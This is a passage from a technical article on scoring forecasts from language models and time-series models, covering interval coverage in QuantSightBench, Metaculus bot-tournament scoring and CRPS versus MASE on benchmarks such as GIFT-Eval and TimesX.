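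Coverage fell as the quantities grew. For answers between 1 and 10, most models' intervals covered more than 80%. For answers above 100,000, most covered less than 65% and several less than half. Coverage also fell as models searched more, from about 86% on questions with one search to 65% on those with five. Qin and Andriushchenko think the extra searches were a sign of harder questions and did not themselves reduce coverage. All the models tended to give relatively wider intervals where their midpoints were further off, but they didn't widen them enough.

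The models rank somewhat differently on the log interval score. GPT-5.4 covered slightly more outcomes than GPT-5.1 but scored clearly worse, because GPT-5.1 concentrated its intervals better. GPT-5.4 also covered more outcomes than Claude Opus 4.6 (75.3% against 73.6%) but scored worse (7.32 against 7.00).

These scores are surprisingly bad. With natural logarithms, a forecaster whose intervals always contained the outcome would score 7.00 even if each upper bound were 1,100 times the lower bound. Most of these questions don't need a range that wide, so a small number of enormous misses probably dominates the averages. For example, answering in single units instead of millions can add about 20 × ln 1,000,000 = 276 points to the score for a question. Twenty-five such errors in 1,000 questions would add 6.9 to the average. The prompt tells models to match the units of the question, but if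 some still failed to, the ranking partly measures careful reading. Reporting the median score alongside the mean would help show how much a few large misses affect the results.

### Reasoning effort and the requested confidence level

Qin and Andriushchenko varied how much four of the models reasoned before answering. This time the models had the background text but no search tool. Each cell gives coverage, then the mean log interval score.

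| Effort | GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 77.1%, 7.43 | 65.4%, 7.45 | 69.9%, 8.35 | 63.1%, 8.62 |
| Medium | 78.4%, 6.97 | 69.7%, 7.05 | 71.4%, 8.12 | not available |
| High | 76.0%, 7.42 | 72.6%, 6.74 | 72.7%, 7.80 | 65.0%, 8.29 |

More effort helped Claude Opus 4.5 considerably and the other Claude and Gemini models a little. GPT-5.1 did best at medium effort. The largest gain, seven points, closed less than a third of the gap to 90%.

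Stating the confidence level mattered about as much. When the prompt asked for a range without saying how likely it should be to contain the answer, GPT-5.4's coverage fell from 75.3% to 68.2% and Claude Opus 4.6's from 73.6% to 67.0%. Both log interval scores rose above 10. The lower coverage doesn't prove overconfidence here, because a forecaster free to choose the level might give a range of one standard deviation either side of its estimate, which should cover 68%.

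Qin and Andriushchenko also asked three models for 80%, 90% and 95% intervals. The models widened their intervals as the requested level rose, but not by enough, and the shortfall grew with the level. Older and smaller models barely adjusted theirs. In *LLMs are Overconfident*, Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) asked for ranges on estimation puzzles, such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania, with answers to the nearest power of ten. GPT-4o-mini's intervals contained the answer 63% of the time at a requested 90%, 59% at 95% and 64% at 99%. Epstein and colleagues suggest that a model reasons from only part of the distribution its evidence implies. If so, asking for more certainty makes the interval cover more of that part, but the interval never reaches the tails of the full distribution.

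An evaluator can correct the coverage of a model's intervals after the model has produced them. Epstein and colleagues took questions with known answers and measured how far each answer lay outside the model's interval, counting the distance as negative if it lay inside. They found the margin that would have made the intervals contain the answer for the desired share of questions, and added it to both ends of every new interval. This method, conformal prediction, brought coverage close to the requested levels and cut GPT-4o-mini's interval score at 99% from 238 to 109. Like attaching past errors to a point forecast, it requires new questions that resemble the old ones. Qin and Andriushchenko wanted to know whether models could produce good intervals unaided, which this correction can't show.

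### Ranking by midpoints

If Qin and Andriushchenko had ranked the models by the error of each interval's midpoint, they would have had no evidence of overconfidence. B and C have the same midpoint, $102, and would tie on every question.

A test with known probabilities shows how much such a ranking can miss. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) told models a person's sex and minimum age and asked for the age at death. The models also had to give the probability that their guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables supplied the actual probability, so luck did not affect the grading. The best possible guesses would have been within the specified range 56.8% of the time.

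| Model | Actual chance of being close enough | Stated chance |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 53.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 54.0% | 49.8% |
| GPT-4o | 54.5% | 59.8% |
| Claude Haiku 3 | 53.0% | 79.8% |

The four models' guesses are almost equally accurate, so the guesses alone give little reason to prefer one model, but their stated chances differ by 30 percentage points. Averaged over all 11 models, the stated chance of being within one year was 34.2%, while the actual chance was 9.6%. Models aren't always overconfident, however, as Michael and colleagues found a tendency towards underconfidence on easier questions.

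Midpoints are also poor summaries of skewed quantities. A forecaster who thinks a new disease will cause between 10 and 1,000 cases may well have a median near 100, but the midpoint of that range is 505. Qin and Andriushchenko also ask for a median in their prompt, but they use the midpoint to measure error.

### OpenEstimate: central estimates and CRPS side by side

*OpenEstimate* (Renda, Ross and colleagues, 2025) graded the same answers both as point estimates and as distributions. It asked models for 178 statistics about salaries, health and company funding, such as the average weight of US adults who have diabetes and a certain level of mercury in their blood. These are existing facts, not forecasts, but the conditions were combined at random, so hardly anyone will have published them. A model answered by choosing a normal, lognormal or beta distribution and setting its parameters.

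Renda and colleagues compared each model with an estimate from five records drawn at random from the data, for example five patients. They divided the absolute error of the distribution's mean by the error of the five-record estimate, and did the same with the CRPS, which grades the whole distribution. A ratio above 1 means that the model did worse than five records. The CRPS ratios were:

| Model | Health | Company funding | Salaries |
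|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 1.17 | 1.01 | 2.42 |
| o3-mini | 1.35 | 0.99 | 3.17 |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.65 | 1.04 | 2.50 |
| GPT-4o | 1.86 | 1.10 | 3.31 |
| Llama 3 70B | 2.76 | 1.13 | 4.56 |

Most models did no better than five records on either the error of their central estimates or the CRPS, and Llama 3 70B stood out as weak on both. The other models hardly differed in the error of their central estimates, but GPT-4o's CRPS on health was 59% worse than o4-mini's. An evaluator with only the point errors would have missed most of the advantage of the models trained to reason.

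For company funding, the models' central estimates were less accurate than those from five records, and the models were more confident, yet their CRPS was about the same. Part of the explanation may be that Renda and colleagues grade the mean by absolute error, when the median is the estimate that minimizes expected absolute error. The CRPS doesn't have this problem because it scores the whole distribution. In a lognormal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 on the log scale, the mean is 65% above the median, so expressing great uncertainty about a startup's funding pushes a model's central estimate upwards.

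OpenEstimate gives mixed evidence on overconfidence. The models' distributions were too narrow for health and company funding but too wide for salaries. A model's stated uncertainty predicted its error well only for health.

### Questions with settled answers

Some of QuantSightBench's questions look too easy for a forecasting test. One asks how much climate finance developed countries agreed to provide each year by 2035. Countries had agreed on the answer, $300 billion, at a UN summit in November 2024. Another asks how many deaths from the June 2025 Air India crash officials had confirmed by October 2025. The answer, 260, was probably in the news well before October.

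A model that remembers or finds such a figure can give a narrow interval and still cover the answer, so coverage on truly open questions is probably lower than the published numbers. If a fifth of the questions had such figures and Gemini 3.1 Pro covered all of them, it would have covered 73.9% of the others.

Mistakes in the answers, which the pipeline extracts from news articles, would have the opposite effect, because a wrong answer counts against a good interval. But if 5% of the answers were wrong and fell outside every interval, a perfectly calibrated model would still cover 85.5% of the answers, more than any of the 11 models did.

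### Newer models

Newer models have since replaced those tested in QuantSightBench, and no results for the newer models on the same questions seem to have appeared by early December 2026. Related tests suggest that the problem persists. In *CausalDS* (2026), twelve models analyzed data and gave 95% intervals for the size of causal effects. Every model's intervals contained the true value less than 95% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra's did so only 46% of the time. Of the intervals that missed, 72% were in roughly the right place but too narrow. To contain the true value in those cases, GLM 5.3, which had the best coverage, would have needed intervals 1.8 times as wide, and GPT-5.5 would have needed them six to eight times as wide. Estimating an effect from noisy data is a different task from forecasting the news, so these figures aren't directly comparable with QuantSightBench's.

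Chen, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving with Open Worlds*, come closer to the original task, using questions written from each day's news that resolve the following day. For quantities, they ask for seven quantiles, which give a median and three intervals, and combine the interval scores into one figure. They ran GPT-5.6 Sol inside five agent programs, which handle the searching and organize the reasoning. The five versions performed similarly on multiple-choice questions, answering between 69.5% and 72.3% correctly. On quantities, four scored between 0.87 and 0.92, where lower is better, and the fifth scored 4.15.

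## Whole distributions for numeric questions: the Metaculus bot tournaments

The seven quantiles in the test by Chen, Liang and colleagues describe a quantity more fully than QuantSightBench's two bounds, but they still leave gaps. The forecasting platform Metaculus avoids these gaps by asking for a probability density across a whole range of values. Since 2024 it has run tournaments, now called FutureEval, in which "bots" (forecasting programs built on language models) compete with each other and with a team of ten professional forecasters. The 2024 tournaments had only yes/no questions. Metaculus added multiple-choice and numeric questions in early 2025, and by spring 2026, 31% of the questions were numeric. One was about the average US price of regular gasoline in April 2026, which turned out to be $4.103 a gallon.

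### From a few percentiles to a curve

Every numeric question has a lower and an upper bound. A forecast consists of a probability density between the bounds and separate probabilities that the outcome will fall below or above them. The total probability must be 1. If a bound is closed, the outcome cannot fall beyond it, so the probability on that side is zero.

Some bots start from a few percentiles and use ordinary software to compute the rest of the distribution. According to Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, the best open-source bot of spring 2026, nostreambot, takes the median of several models' forecasts and smooths the result with PCHIP. PCHIP fits a smooth curve through a set of points without letting it dip between them, so the cumulative distribution never decreases. The winner, GreeneiBot2, builds its curves from percentiles and "spikes", which are concentrations of probability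 at particular values.

Bots can make errors on numeric questions that they can't make on yes/no questions. After the April to June 2025 tournament, Metaculus asked the prize winners what others could learn from their experience. One reported that about 30% of individual runs failed on numeric and multiple-choice questions, usually because the model's percentiles were out of order. In one case, the list began at 27.9 and ended with 25.3 as the 90th percentile. Another bot maker's biggest loss came from a mix-up over units of millions.

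### The log score with a floor and a cap

To score a numeric forecast, rescale the range so that it runs from 0 to 1, and let f(y) be the forecast's density at the outcome y. The log score is

Log score = ln f(y)

A flat distribution, which treats every value in the range as equally likely, has a density of 1 everywhere and scores 0. Densities can be greater than 1, so this score can be positive, unlike the log score for a yes/no question. If the outcome falls outside the range, Metaculus scores the probability the forecaster gave to values beyond that end of the range, as it would for a yes/no question.

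Without limits on the density, the formula could give a point forecast such as "$102" an infinitely good or infinitely bad score. According to Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, the platform prevents both by adding a uniform layer of height 0.01 to every density and capping densities at about 35.

The Baseline score compares a forecast with the flat distribution. For yes/no questions it is 100 × (1 + log₂ p), where p is the probability given to what happened, so 50% scores 0 and certainty would score 100. For numeric questions, the published limits imply

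Baseline score = 50 × ln(f(y)/b)

where b is the density of the flat distribution. Metaculus chose the scaling so that average scores on the two kinds of question would roughly match. The worst possible numeric score is −230, which is 50 × ln 0.01. The best is +183, slightly more than 50 × ln 35 = 178. The difference probably comes from questions with two open bounds. If the flat distribution leaves 5% beyond each end of the range, its density inside is 0.9, and 50 × ln(35/0.9) is 183.

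Metaculus' choice of range affects the score. Suppose the question is where the $100 share will close, with closed bounds at $50 and $150, and forecaster B's distribution (mean $102, standard deviation $8) is correct. B's expected Baseline score is then +55. With bounds at $0 and $500, it would be about +135 even though B would know no more, because the flat distribution used for comparison would be spread over a range five times as wide. On a range wider than about $700, the cap would prevent B from submitting the full curve.

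### A point forecast as the narrowest allowed spike

A bot that has only a point estimate of $102 can come close to submitting it by putting all its probability into the narrowest band the cap allows. On the range from $50 to $150, that band is $2.83 wide and runs from $100.59 to $103.41. The score is +178 if the share closes inside the band and −230 if it closes anywhere else.

If h is the chance of a hit, the spike matches the flat distribution when

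178h − 230(1 − h) = 0

which gives h = 230/408, or 56%. (Using the published +183 also gives 56%.) A forecaster who is right less often than that would do better to claim no knowledge at all.

Under B's distribution, the share has only a 14% chance of closing inside the band. Even if C's much narrower distribution (standard deviation $2) were correct, the chance would be 52%, which is still not enough. The table shows the scores if the share closes at $97, then the expected scores if B is right.

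| Forecast | Baseline score at $97 | Expected Baseline score |
|---|---|---|
| B (standard deviation $8) | +70 | +55 |
| Flat from $50 to $150 | 0 | 0 |
| C (standard deviation $2) | −7 | −48 |
| A's "$102" as a spike | −230 | −173 |

The floor helps A most. Without it, A's expected score would be −∞, because the spike has zero density outside the band. C's expected score would be about −250 instead of −48, because C's curve gives so little density to closes far from $102.

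A forecaster who believes that a spike has a 56% chance of being right can do better than break even by putting 56% of the probability there and spreading the rest evenly over the range. This raises the expected score from 0 to about +67, and the gain comes entirely from allowing for the 44% chance of a miss.

Human forecasters don't always beat the flat distribution, which treats every value as equally likely. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* reports that about 70% of the predictions in place when a question closed had a positive log score, meaning they did better than the flat distribution.

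### Peer and head-to-head scores

The bot tournaments rank entrants by a Peer score, which compares each forecaster with the other competitors instead of with a flat distribution. It is the average difference between one forecaster's log score and everyone else's, multiplied by 100 for yes/no and multiple-choice questions. For numeric questions, the published limits of ±408 imply a factor of 50, since 50 × ln(35/0.01) is 408. The scores on any question add up to zero.

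If A, B and C were the only entrants and the share closed at $97, their Peer scores would be −262, +189 and +74. C gets a positive score even though its forecast did worse than the flat distribution, because A's did much worse still. You therefore can't tell from a Peer score whether a forecast was useful, but the score does adjust for difficulty, and it depends much less on the width of the range than the Baseline score does.

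For comparisons between bots and professionals, Metaculus uses the same calculation with only two participants, a bot team and a professional team. On a question that resolves "yes", the bot team's head-to-head score is

100 × ln(bot team's probability / professional team's probability)

A score of −20 means that the bots gave the outcome about 82% as much probability as the professionals did.

Metaculus combines the forecasts of a team's members by taking the median of their probabilities on yes/no questions and the average of their densities on numeric ones. Under the log score, a team never scores worse on a numeric question than its members do on average, because the logarithm is concave and the log of an average is therefore never lower than the average of the logs. If nine of ten members put almost no density at the outcome and the tenth has a density of 10 there, the team has a density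 of about 1 and scores roughly the same as the flat distribution.

### Results by type of question

The bot team consists of the ten bots that did best on questions the professionals didn't see. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals won clearly on every type of question. By spring 2026, the gap had almost closed. The table gives the bot team's average head-to-head score. The number in brackets is the geometric average of the probability or density the bot team gave to the outcome divided by the professionals'.

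| Type of question | April to June 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | −14.8 (0.86) | −2.51 (0.98) |
| Multiple-choice | −32.9 (0.72) | −5.02 (0.95) |
| Numeric | −23.2 (0.63) | +3.47 (1.07) |
| All questions | −20.03 | −1.25 |

The multiples for numeric questions depend on the assumed factor of 50. With that factor, the 2025 bots were weakest on numeric questions, although their score looks worse on multiple-choice questions. The density they assigned to the actual numeric value was only 63% of what the professionals assigned.

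The samples are small. In 2025 there were 55 yes/no, 17 multiple-choice and 21 numeric questions. In spring 2026 there were 63, 9 and 27, but the +3.47 covers only 21 of the numeric questions. The overall average implies about +1 on the other six. Metaculus gives no confidence interval for the numeric scores because those scores failed a normality test.

The 95% interval for the overall spring score, from −4.87 to 2.37, implies a standard deviation of roughly 18 points per question. If numeric questions varied as much as the rest, the average over 21 of them would have a standard error of about 4 points, so the score of +3.47 could easily be due to chance. The 27-point improvement since 2025 is less likely to be due to chance, since the same method gives a standard error of about 10 points for the difference.

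In spring 2026, the professionals outscored the bots on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins, so the professionals led by only 1.25 points on average, with a one-sided p-value of 0.247.

The summer 2026 result was even closer. Wilson reports that the bot team scored −0.26, with a two-sided p-value of 0.935. The change since spring was also not statistically significant. Four of the ten professionals individually beat every bot, down from nine in the spring. Adding more bots to the team didn't help, and a team of all 274 would have scored −12.08.

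### Did the new question types hold the bots back?

The bots' scores fell in early 2025, when Metaculus introduced numeric and multiple-choice questions. The bot team scored −11.3 and −8.9 in the two 2024 tournaments, then −17.7 and −20.03 in the next two. Metaculus suggested that the new question types might be responsible, since bots found them difficult.

The 2025 figures partly support this. On yes/no questions alone, the bots scored −14.8 in the second quarter, down from an average of about −10 in 2024. The new question types therefore account for roughly half of the ten-point drop. The other half could be chance, as the confidence intervals are about 20 points wide. It could also reflect better opponents, because the professionals had had time to learn to work as a team.

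Metaculus also kept a bot running on GPT-4o with only slight changes. It came 4th in the first tournament but 82nd out of 96 in the fourth, which suggests that the competition among bots had become much stronger, even as the bot team's score against the professionals fell. However, a similar bot running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved up and down the rankings, so the rank of an almost unchanged bot isn't a very reliable measure of the competition.

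The bots' results a year later indicate that language models could handle numeric questions. Their earlier weakness may have been partly due to omissions in their prompts. Three of the ten bots on the 2025 team were Metaculus' own, and their prompt didn't mention the upper and lower bounds of numeric questions. Metaculus later changed the prompt to handle bounds better. This change can't directly explain the team's improvement, because none of Metaculus' own bots made the team in spring 2026, but other bot makers may have fixed similar problems.

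Metaculus rejects a numeric forecast that puts little or no probability inside the question's range. Without this rule, a bot that confused units could receive an extremely bad score. A few such errors may dominate a model's average in QuantSightBench. In the bot tournament, a bot whose forecast is rejected is treated as not having forecast that question and gets zero points, so it avoids the penalty for some of its worst mistakes.

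This could inflate the bot team's score. If one of ten members submits a useless distribution, the team's average density at the outcome falls by about a tenth, which lowers its score on that question by about 5 points (50 × ln 0.9). Rejecting the forecast prevents that loss, which is larger than the team's +3.47 average. But the rule could explain the whole result only if the team had a forecast rejected on most numeric questions, which seems unlikely. The rule was also in force in 2025, when the bots lost badly.

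### Spikes on whole numbers

Bots could also gain an advantage under the log score without knowing more about the outcome. One question was how many commercial aircraft Airbus would deliver in a month, on a range from 0 to 150. The answer had to be a whole number, but Metaculus had set up the question as if fractions were also possible. Some bot makers noticed and put all their probability on the whole numbers. Metaculus calls the result a "porcupine distribution".

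If half the positions on a scale are impossible, a bot that avoids them can double its density everywhere else and gain 50 × ln 2, or about 35 points. The professionals drew their curves by clicking on a screen and couldn't easily do the same. Entrants in the 2005 Southampton challenge had already exploited this weakness. Metaculus converts such questions, when it finds them, to discrete ones, which score the probability of each possible value instead of a density. Any questions it missed would have slightly inflated the bots' numeric scores.

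A forecaster would gain almost nothing from the trick under the CRPS, because moving probability by a fraction of an aircraft hardly changes the chance of "at most 60 deliveries".

### Why the log score and the CRPS can disagree

The log score uses only the density at the outcome. If A submits the spike and the share closes at $103.50, nine cents above the band, A scores −230, the same as if it had closed at $60. Under the CRPS, with "$102" treated as certain, A would score 1.50 for a close at $103.50 and 42 for a close at $60.

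This can change a ranking. If B's distribution is right, the expected CRPS is 4.51 for B, 5.45 for C, 5.94 for A's spike and 9.01 for the flat distribution, where lower is better. The flat distribution came second under the Baseline score, ahead of both C and A, but it comes last on the CRPS because most of its probability is far from where the share will close. Both scores are proper, so B comes first under both. In this example, the Baseline score penalizes overconfidence more than vagueness, and the CRPS does the reverse.

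The log score is well suited to comparing forecasters across questions on different scales. Changing the units, or taking logarithms of the quantity, multiplies every forecaster's density at the outcome by the same factor, which cancels when Metaculus compares two forecasters. (The floor and the cap disturb this slightly.) The CRPS depends on the scale, so an evaluator has to rescale its scores before averaging them across questions, and the choice of scale can affect which forecaster ranks first.

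In a May 2023 analysis, Metaculus applied both scores to its record on questions about artificial intelligence and compared two ways of combining its users' forecasts. The Community Prediction is a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. The Metaculus Prediction gives more weight to users with good records, then pushes the combined forecast towards the extremes to offset typical human biases.

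| Forecast | Brier score, 64 yes/no questions | CRPS, 88 numeric questions | Log score, numeric questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Community Prediction | 0.207 | 0.096 | 0.969 |
| Metaculus Prediction | 0.182 | 0.103 | 0.842 |
| No knowledge (50%, or flat) | 0.250 | 0.172 | 0 |

Lower is better for the Brier score and the CRPS, but higher is better for the log score. The Metaculus Prediction was better on yes/no questions, but the Community Prediction was better on numeric ones by both the CRPS and the log score. A reader who missed the difference in direction commented that the CRPS and the log score ranked the two forecasts in opposite orders, then corrected the comment.

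One of the analysts described the forecasts as roughly level on the CRPS, but with the Community Prediction more clearly ahead on the log score. He attributed the difference mainly to overconfidence. On the numeric questions with the worst results, the community had been too confident, and pushing its forecast further towards the extremes made the results worse. Metaculus had rescaled each range to run from 0 to 1, so the CRPS could not exceed 1 on any question, whereas the log score could be arbitrarily bad.

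Metaculus also concluded that its forecasters did better on numeric questions than on yes/no ones, because 0.096 is lower than 0.207. The two scores are hard to compare because the CRPS covers every threshold in the range, and thresholds near the ends are often easy. The Community Prediction improved on the score of the "no knowledge" forecasts by 44% on numeric questions and 17% on yes/no questions, which also suggests that forecasters did better on numeric questions. But a wider range would make the flat "no knowledge" distribution easier to beat, so the 44% depends partly on where Metaculus put the bounds.

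The analyst, when asked which score was preferable, said that scores like the log score are more appealing in theory but probably add noise in practice. Added noise is a serious drawback when a comparison has only 21 numeric questions. Reporting the CRPS beside the head-to-head score would show whether the bots' +3.47 in spring 2026 came from distributions that were closer to the outcomes overall or from a few well-placed peaks.

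## Time-series models: benchmarks that mix both kinds of forecast

Metaculus has to ask its bots for a distribution, and some bots get the format wrong. Time-series models, which forecast from past values, often produce a distribution every time they run. Researchers used to fit a separate model to each dataset. Since about 2023, they have also built models that train once on a large collection of series and then forecast new series without further training.

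In *t0*, Meyer, Sole and colleagues (2026) trained a time-series model on about 24 million series, most of them artificial. For each future time step, it gives the 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 90% quantiles. Other models draw random samples from a distribution, and some older neural networks give only a single value per step. Benchmarks therefore often have to grade point forecasts and distributions together.

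### MASE, the error of the median

Meyer and colleagues call GIFT-Eval the standard benchmark for pretrained forecasting models. It has 97 tasks from seven fields, including energy, sales and healthcare, and scores every model on two measures.

The mean absolute scaled error, or MASE, is for point forecasts. It divides the average error of the forecast by the average error that a seasonal no-change forecast would have made on past data. The seasonal no-change forecast repeats the value from one season earlier, such as the same weekday last week:

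MASE = average of |y − x| over the forecast period ÷ average of |yₜ − yₜ₋ₘ| over the past

Here x is the forecast, y is the outcome and m is the length of the season in time steps. If a shop's sales differ by an average of 20 units from one Monday to the next, and a model misses by an average of 15 units, the model's MASE is 0.75. GIFT-Eval uses the model's median as the point forecast, which is the right choice when forecasts are scored by absolute error.

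The benchmark then divides each model's MASE on each task by that of the baseline, the seasonal no-change forecast, and takes the geometric mean of these ratios over the 97 tasks. A figure of 0.69 means the model's errors were typically 31% smaller than the baseline's. Because the mean is geometric, changing the baseline would multiply every model's figure by the same factor and leave the ranking unchanged.

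Qiao, Pan and colleagues (2026) show a forecast that has a favorable MASE of 0.662 but misses all the sharp spikes in the series. Leaving the spikes out may be correct for a median forecast. If each hour independently has a 20% chance of a spike, the median for every hour is "no spike", although a full day is almost certain to contain at least one. The 90% quantile would show the risk.

### From pinball loss to CRPS

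GIFT-Eval's other measure is an approximation of the CRPS, computed from quantiles. Its building block is the pinball loss. For a forecast x of the quantile at level q, and an outcome y, the loss is

q(y − x) if y is at or above x, and (1 − q)(x − y) if y is below x

At the 90% level, the penalty is 0.9 for each dollar of underestimation and 0.1 for each dollar of overestimation. The buyer of the $100 share faced the same nine-to-one ratio, and the best report is again the 90% quantile.

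Averaging the pinball loss over all levels from 0 to 1 gives exactly half the CRPS. To see why, take the quantiles that lie above the outcome. The quantile at level q costs (1 − q) for every dollar between y and itself. A threshold x above y lies in that stretch whenever q is greater than F(x), the forecaster's probability of an outcome at or below x. The total cost at threshold x is therefore

∫ (1 − q) dq from F(x) to 1 = ½(1 − F(x))²

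The outcome fell below x, so the Brier score for that threshold is (1 − F(x))², and the pinball losses add up to half of that. The same argument works for thresholds below the outcome, so the CRPS is twice the average pinball loss.

According to Lipiecki and Weron (2026), in *Foundation models for electricity price forecasting and battery arbitrage*, several electricity price studies leave out the doubling and report the average pinball loss over 99 percentiles as the CRPS, so their values are half the true ones. Forecaster B, whose CRPS was 3.08 when the share closed at $97, would get about 1.55 by this method.

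Omitting the factor of two can't change a ranking within one study if every entrant's score lacks it. But it misleads anyone who compares studies, and it breaks the rule that the CRPS of a point forecast is its absolute error. Forecaster A's estimate of $102 missed by $5, so it would score 2.5 instead of 5. If a table listed A's absolute error of 5 beside B's halved CRPS, B's advantage would look twice as large as it is. GIFT-Eval includes the factor, although dividing by the baseline's score would cancel it.

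GIFT-Eval averages over only nine levels, from 10% to 90%. This leaves out the outermost levels, where the loss is usually small, so B's score at $97 becomes 3.37 instead of 3.08, while A's stays at 5. For a bell curve, the penalty for a perfectly placed point forecast falls from 41% to 29%.

The nine levels also leave out the tails. The released software for t0-alpha, the smaller of Meyer and colleagues' two models, returns the 90% quantile when a user asks for the 99% quantile. Across GIFT-Eval, outcomes exceeded this supposed 99% quantile 10.7% of the time instead of 1%. Extending the tails with a simple formula reduced that to 1.6%, but it could not change the model's GIFT-Eval score.

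### Where the two rankings agree

Meyer and colleagues list both measures for 18 pretrained models. The table shows 11 of them, with ranks out of 18. Lower scores are better.

| Model | CRPS | Rank | MASE | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM-3.0 | 0.456 | 1 | 0.667 | 1 |
| Granite-PatchTST-FM | 0.467 | 2 | 0.685 | 2 |
| t0-beta | 0.474 | 3 | 0.687 | 3 |
| Toto-2.0-2.5B | 0.476 | 4 | 0.696 | 5 |
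| Tafsut | 0.481 | 7 | 0.693 | 4 |
| Chronos-2 | 0.485 | 9 | 0.698 | 7 |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 0.490 | 11 | 0.705 | 10 |
| Moirai-2.0 | 0.516 | 14 | 0.728 | 14 |
| Toto-1.0 | 0.517 | 15 | 0.750 | 15 |
| TempoPFN | 0.533 | 16 | 0.788 | 18 |
| Sundial | 0.559 | 18 | 0.750 | 16 |

The two rankings are nearly the same, with a rank correlation of 0.97. On TIME, Qiao and colleagues' benchmark of newer data, the rankings of 13 models differ only by three swaps of adjacent models. We would expect this agreement when every model supplies a reasonable distribution, because one of the nine quantile levels is the median, and a model that misplaces its median usually misplaces the neighboring quantiles too.

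The clearest disagreement is near the bottom, where Toto-1.0 and Sundial have almost identical MASEs but Sundial's CRPS is 8% worse. Sundial's spread may be less accurate, but the two measures also weight the data differently. MASE rescales each series separately, whereas GIFT-Eval's CRPS adds up the losses within a dataset and divides by the total size of the values, so series with large values count for more. The benchmark fev-bench avoids this by dividing its quantile losses by the same past errors that MASE uses.

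Many differences between adjacently ranked models are also too small to matter. Wen, Gifford and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Generic Transformer*, resampled the 97 tasks to compare their model with Chronos-2, TimesFM-2.5 and a third leading model, and found no statistically significant difference on either measure.

### A reversal in a live benchmark

*LiveHouse-TS* (Wen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports very different results from tests on data that arrive after the forecasts are made. Over ten datasets in June 2026, TimesFM-2.5 had the best average rank of 12 methods on squared error, 3.30. On the CRPS, its average rank was 9.20, worse than that of ARIMA, a statistical method from 1970. Moirai-2.0 had the best average rank on the CRPS, 2.30.

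Wen, Zhou and colleagues conclude that older benchmarks miss weaknesses that appear when conditions change, but there may be a simpler explanation. Their system scores a lone point forecast as if it assigned 100% probability to that value. If the system received only a single value from TimesFM-2.5, the missing spread would count fully against the model, which could easily move it from the top of the ranking to near the bottom. On GIFT-Eval, which scores its quantiles, TimesFM-2.5 has a better CRPS than Moirai-2.0.

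The weekly CRPS rankings that followed support the same conclusion. In the four weeks from the end of June, first place rotated among four models, including TimesFM-2.5. A change in which outputs the system scored would explain this more easily than a sudden improvement in the model's uncertainty estimates, though a change in the data could also have contributed.

### TimesX: ten runs treated as a distribution

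Language models can be entered in these contests too, and they can use information that purely numerical models can't. *Rethinking Multimodal Time-Series Forecasting Evaluation* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark, TimesX, to test this. It covers 190 quantities, including weekly search interest, daily commodity prices and exchange rates. Each comes with text describing the series, upcoming holidays, related series and recent news. A model is given 96 past values and forecasts the next 12. The roughly 2,400 forecast periods all begin after June 2024, the latest training cutoff among the main language models.

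The main ranking uses MASE because, as Liu and colleagues explain, most of the language-model methods return only point forecasts. GPT-4o (0.643) and the numerical model TimesFM-2.5 (0.645) scored almost the same. The best result, 0.619, came from averaging the forecasts of TimesFM-2.5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

A supplementary test uses the CRPS. Liu and colleagues ran each method ten times on the same question and treated the ten answers as random draws from its predictive distribution. All three language models then beat all three time-series models:

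| Model | Type | MASE | CRPS | CRPS ÷ MASE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | language | 0.643 | 0.258 | 0.40 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | language | 0.650 | 0.276 | 0.42 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | language | 0.708 | 0.277 | 0.39 |
| Sundial | time series | 0.771 | 0.278 | 0.36 |
| TimesFM-2.5 | time series | 0.645 | 0.293 | 0.45 |
| Moirai-2.0 | time series | 0.722 | 0.327 | 0.45 |

Liu and colleagues suggest that the language models used the text to spread their probability over several plausible futures. But the result depends heavily on what varied between the ten runs. TimesFM-2.5 and Moirai-2.0 calculate their quantiles directly, so ten runs on the same input should give the same median, and the CRPS of ten identical values is their absolute error.

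The last column fits this explanation. If the CRPS of TimesFM-2.5 and Moirai-2.0 is only an absolute error on another scale, dividing it by MASE should give about the same number for both, and it does (0.454 and 0.453). Sundial, which generates its forecasts by random sampling, has the lowest ratio here but the highest of the three on GIFT-Eval, which uses the models' own distributions. The explanation is an inference from rounded averages, and Liu and colleagues could check it by publishing how much each model's ten runs differed.

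If this is right, the time-series models lost because the test discarded the distributions they had calculated. TimesFM-2.5's CRPS would need to be only 12% lower to match GPT-4o's. When Lipiecki and Weron scored TimesFM-2.5's own quantiles on electricity prices, its CRPS was 24% below its absolute error, and Moirai-2.0's was about 26% below. Gains of that size on TimesX would put both models ahead of GPT-4o.

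### Is the spread between runs a forecast?

A language model writes a number piece by piece, drawing each piece at random from a probability distribution. A setting called temperature controls how random the draws are, so the spread of the model's answers depends partly on whoever runs the test. Liu and colleagues used the settings recommended by OpenRouter, a service that provides access to many models. At a temperature of zero, GPT-4o's ten answers would be nearly identical and its CRPS would be close to its absolute error, even though the model itself would be the same. An evaluator could also raise the temperature until the score stopped improving.

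The spread can be informative, because a model's answers may well vary more on questions where the evidence is weak. But it measures how much the model's best guess varies, which may be much smaller than the uncertainty about the outcome. An analyst who believes in B's distribution should answer "$102" to each of ten requests for a single best guess. Her answers would have no spread, although her distribution has a standard deviation of $8.

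The second form of the CRPS deducts half the average distance between two runs, which would halve the score if the runs came from the true distribution. If we take TimesFM-2.5 and Moirai-2.0 as the case with no deduction, the TimesX figures imply a deduction of only about 12% for GPT-4o, 6% for Gemini and 14% for DeepSeek-V3. Two GPT-4o runs were then, on average, only about a quarter as far from each other as they were from the outcome. On this rough estimate, the language models' runs were far too close together, and the models won because even a small spread lowers the score.

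### What ten runs can and can't measure

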